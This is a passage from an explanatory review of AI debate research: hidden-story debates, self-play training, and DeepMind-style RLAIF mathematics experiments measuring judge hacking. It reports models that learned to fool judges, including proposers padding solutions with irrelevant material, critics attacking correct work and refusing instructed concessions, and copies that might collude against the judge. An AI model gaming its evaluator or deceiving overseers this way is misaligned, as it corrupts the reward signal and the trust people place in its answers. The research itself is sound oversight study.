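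The honest debater could instead offer its record on earlier scans where a biopsy later settled the question. This might persuade a sensible judge, but the judge would be relying on the model's past performance without assessing its reason for this answer. A model that was honest only when people could check its answers would have an equally good record.

Neither version of the objection applies to hidden stories, because the decisive evidence is usually a sentence in ordinary English. The experiments on COVID-19 and scientific developments don't test the objection much either. Their questions require specialist facts, but a debater can state those facts in a sentence or two.

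The nearest evidence comes from the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where judges often failed to use a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out. But the debater could explain those flaws in simple words, so the puzzles can't show what happens when no clear explanation exists. A better test would use scans or similar data on which a model reliably outperforms people and later events reveal the correct answer. Experimenters could then compare judges who hear a debate with judges who see only the model's track record.

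### Debaters trained to be honest

Debate assumes that both sides argue as well as they can and, as Irving and colleagues recognised, that they are evenly matched. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* adds that we should expect stronger debaters to win even from the weaker side, as stronger players do in Go. A losing debater may also complicate the dispute on purpose, because it has a better chance of winning when the outcome is harder to predict.

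Most experiments use two copies of one model, which makes the debaters equal in general ability but doesn't make them equally good at defending true and false answers. Developers train chatbots to be honest, and in Khan and colleagues' early trials, models assigned a wrong answer often conceded. If the dishonest debater concedes in one debate out of five, a judge who is right 75% of the time in the other debates will appear to be right 80% of the time.

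Hiding the story makes debaters less likely to concede, but the strict word limits leave a liar little room to complicate the dispute. Success on QuALITY therefore shows that judges can handle a current model arguing briefly for a plausible wrong answer, which is very different from handling a capable deceiver that chooses its own tactics.

Carro and colleagues similarly expected their debaters, which developers had trained to be truthful, to drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue consistently with the general belief behind its statement. In a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

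The rule kept the debaters apart, but it may also have made lying harder. The dishonest debater had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, and anyone who remembers Concorde would know that was false. A more skilful liar could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what US policy was. Judges without sources would have found that claim much harder to assess.

Honesty training doesn't make current models incapable of misleading people. When a GPT-4o consultant defended the wrong answer in the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended with the right one in only about 37% of sessions. When GPT-4 did the same in Michael and colleagues' hidden-text consultancies, the figure was 87%. The models, judges and questions all differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better lying. But it would be unwise to treat the clumsy lies in the early hidden-text experiments as typical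 of what a model can do.

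## Training debaters to win

Most experiments so far did not reward debaters for convincing the judge of a false answer. Debate as Irving and colleagues designed it would reward them every time they did so.

### Why prompting isn't enough

In a 2018 post about the proposal, OpenAI hoped that "properly trained" debaters would behave well on questions far beyond the judge's abilities. The theorems about debate also concern players who try as hard as they can to win. When a prompted model loses while defending a false answer, we can't tell whether it lost because truth has an advantage or because it hadn't been trained to win.

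Most of the experiments so far measured how often the judge was right, but a developer who trains a model by debate wants the model's own answers to improve. The judge's verdicts then matter only as a source of reward, so some can be wrong as long as correct answers get more reward than incorrect ones on average.

The usual substitute for training is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N drafts and the experimenters keep the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues used it in their persuasiveness tournament. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, describes its effect with a formula. Rank a pool of *P* drafts from 1, the least persuasive, to *P*, the most persuasive. If you draw *n* drafts at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best, the chance of keeping the draft ranked *r* is

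(*r*/*P*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*P*)ⁿ

With 50 drafts and 10 draws, the top draft's chance rises from 2% to about 18%.

A tactic that appears in one draft out of 10,000 will appear in only about 0.16% of sets of 16 drafts, but training can reinforce it whenever it appears, until the model uses it on every question. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In an online discussion of persuasive debaters, one commenter called best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning, while another thought the two matched only moderately.

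### Single speeches about a hidden story

In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described an early attempt at real training. The debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2, and the judge couldn't see the QuALITY stories. In earlier trials, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's.

The reward depended on the ratio of the probabilities the judge gave the two answers. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the ratio was 4, so the debater defending the first answer gained ln 4, or about 1.39, and the other debater lost the same amount.

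The debaters learned to win. Later versions beat earlier ones, and best-of-N sampling made the trained versions even stronger. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the judge to predict the correct answers, and trained a second judge that saw only the questions. Their accuracy on 500 new questions was as follows.

| Training steps | Judge who read the arguments | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
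|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The 4.6-point gain is mainly evidence about training the judge. Each figure in the middle column averages over debaters of every strength, and Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. Anthropic thought this was probably because the models had limited ability. Accuracy was much lower when one debater was much stronger than the other, although the trained judge did better in those cases.

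Anthropic also explained in the update why it used a hidden text. It expected supervisors to face a gap in capability eventually, but thought that hidden stories might involve similar dynamics and were more likely to work with the models of the time.

### Self-play before a fixed judge

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the link Anthropic had looked for. Researchers at New York University trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate hidden QuALITY stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before training the debaters, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though half of them were defending wrong answers.

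Each debater gave two speeches. After learning to imitate existing transcripts, the model improved by self-play:

1. On its first turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continued from each of them. The debater again wrote two alternatives on its second turn, which produced four endings.
3. For each ending, the judge stated its confidence in the debater's answer. The value of a speech was the average confidence over the endings that followed it.
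4. Training pushed the model towards the more valuable speech of each pair, and pushed harder when the difference was larger.

If two speeches had values *v*₁ and *v*₂, training aimed for a model that preferred the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*v*₁ − *v*₂)))

Values of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of about 80%. Nothing in this process tells the debater which answer is correct.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also made consultants more convincing. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate than before.

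The researchers then tried to find out where debate's advantage came from. They compared four arrangements, averaging over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows come from reading a case for each answer and comparing the two. At most two points come from debaters answering each other, and even those might come from better habits learned from having an opponent. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, were judged just as accurately. Refutation was central to Irving and colleagues' argument for debate, but it seems to have added almost nothing to judges' accuracy here.

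Trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than the version trained only to imitate transcripts, while trained consultants seemed to quote less. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the judge seeing more of the story, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The researchers caution that a difference in access to a text may not be the best stand-in for a difference in reasoning ability.

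One result depends less on the hidden story. The researchers showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have adapted more closely to the original judge.

### Mathematics with nothing hidden

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) moved training to a task where the judge sees the whole question. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward, while RLHF uses people's. Researchers at Google DeepMind chose competition-style mathematics so they could use an answer key to see what was happening, but they kept the key out of the debate training.

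A proposer solved each problem, and a critic then argued against the solution. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six of them accepted the solution, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the baseline, the proposer faced the judge without a critic. This was a trained version of open consultancy, the method Roger had argued debate should have to beat. As a high reference point, the researchers also trained a proposer on the answer key.

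| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

This figure, unlike the 62% from Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, measures how well the trained model solves problems. Giving the judge a document could not close the gap.

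The 2.1-point lead is small, and it comes from only three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they concede that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They put more weight on the results after the peak. With the judge alone, the proposer's accuracy fell as training continued, even though its reward kept rising, while with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer would see only the reward and wouldn't know when to stop training, so keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two points suggest.

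### Measuring judge hacking

To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The judge accepts *TP* correct solutions and rejects *FN*, and it accepts *FP* wrong solutions and rejects *TN*. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

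Suppose 70 of a proposer's 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 6 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of about 0.69. Later it accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.92, although it solves no more problems than before. The drop in MCC to about 0.29 shows that the reward rose because the proposer got better at convincing the judge.

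With the judge alone, the MCC declined steadily. The proposer learned to add irrelevant material that influenced the verdict, and one such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also became careless, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's solutions late in training did not show these habits.

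Another experiment suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from the answer key carried over to new problems much less well, but learning to please the judge carried over almost as well as before. The judge often has the same weakness from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on any problem.

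### Why critiques needed a word limit

The critic was also trained to win. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The researchers think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

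A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it within the limit can't help the judge. Khan and colleagues' debaters had the same limit, but a quotation from a story fits within it more easily than the refutation of a proof.

Even with the limit, the critic wasn't honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did because conceding earned no reward. Some of its objections pointed to steps the proposer had really skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Rewards overrode bad instructions too. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought it back to roughly its usual peak accuracy. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

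In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. The proposer's solution has to withstand the harshest criticism available, and nobody uses the critic's words after training. This is reasonable if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones, but the need for a word limit shows that this judge often couldn't.

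The researchers also trained a critic with the answer key. When they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Persuading the judge was thus harder than recognizing a right solution, whereas in a hidden-text debate, a critic that can recognize the right answer can often settle the matter by quoting a line.

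### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

With the standard judge, letting the proposer reply to the critique did not help, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

With this judge, the MCC held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best with a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a critic. This is the best evidence so far that an exchange of arguments, not just a single critique, can make up for a judge's lack of ability.

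Critics facing the weakened judge relied mainly on confident false claims, and proposers answered with heated rhetoric. The judge still seemed to focus more on the mathematics after a rebuttal, perhaps because two conflicting accounts gave it something to check. The researchers call the result a tentative positive sign but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

### Better answers from a hacked judge

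The DeepMind paper compares its results with those of a concurrent project that also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. That project used copies of Qwen3-30B as debaters, and the weaker of its two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. Under that judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than with an answer key. But the judge's verdicts became much worse. Critics learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

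Arcadia Alignment explains that a proposer can improve under such a judge because the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, it reaches the right verdict on only about 36 of them. But it is over three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right. The danger is that nothing keeps the two rejection rates different, and once they are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness.

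Both projects therefore found that a critic can improve the proposer, but their findings about the judge differ. Several differences between the projects could explain this. DeepMind's judge was more capable, and the word limit restrained its critics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the other project's easier problems, and suggests that this is why the other project's researchers capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. The critic had the last word in both of the other project's debate formats, whereas the proposer had it in DeepMind's rebuttal format. The other project's main results also come from a single random seed, and when the judge was as strong as the debaters, the training methods no longer produced clearly different results. Carro and colleagues see debate as a promising way to train models but call preventing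 judge exploitation an open challenge.

### Does the critic need training?

If critics learn to exploit the judge, it may be safer not to train them. Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 with best-of-N sampling, which let its researchers vary the pressure on each side separately. For every question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 texts per question, at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a one-word answer, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

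The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed this. Rebuttals helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt results on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques, rather than using an ordinary prompted critic, made no significant difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

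A follow-up tested two uses of extra critiques separately. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest one added little, except on programs with rebuttals. This suggests that much of the critics' value came from reducing noise in the judge's scores.

Selection can reward a critique that leads the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation, as one of the programming examples shows. A token starts in the middle of a line of three points and moves at random to a neighbouring point. The program had to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit both ends, and its formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6, matching the formula, and left the judge giving the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful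 counterexample. The program was wrong, but the correct average is 5, because the token takes one move to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that the two have to learn together. The two sets of results are compatible if a proposer needs many rounds of training to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on the rest. Arcadia Alignment says its results don't settle whether training the critic is useful, and that harder questions or more pressure on the proposer might show a benefit.

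Basing the rewards on the theory doesn't always solve the problem either. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover–estimator debate, the game in which one side bets on the other's probabilities. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still describe their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

### What winning rewards

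Pressure to win could favour true answers by teaching debaters to choose them, or by helping the correct side improve more with practice than the wrong side. Only the second was possible in the hidden-text studies, because the experimenters assigned the answers. Self-play did help the correct side more, partly because debaters had to quote more of the story to win.

In the mathematics experiments, the proposer chose its own answer, which is closer to the original game. Training to win pushed the proposer towards the truth, at least while a critic and a word limit kept the judge's verdicts informative, but it didn't do the same for the critic. A critic earns its reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and the critics in both projects learned to attack correct work. In Irving and colleagues' game, a player who attacks a true answer should lose because the other side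 can refute the attack. These experiments gave the proposer little or no chance to refute the critic, except in the versions with a rebuttal.

Mathematics is also an easy test of this premise, because the DeepMind judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone and check many of the critic's claims. The researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in tasks with no clear answer. Developers most need debate for those tasks, since an answer key is a better source of reward when one exists.

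The debaters also have to be real opponents. The DeepMind team notes that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. The team plans to start with models that aren't inclined to collude and use training to keep them that way, so the method is meant more to prevent misalignment than to correct it.

None of these studies trained debaters against human judges. The team expects current models to act as judges in their successors' training, while humans write the debate rules and audit the results. Carro and colleagues, whose debates helped people more than they helped most models, doubt that developers can rely on fully automated training when the stakes are high. A human judge might resist the tactics that worked on Flash Lite and Llama, but a model trained against human judges would learn different tactics.
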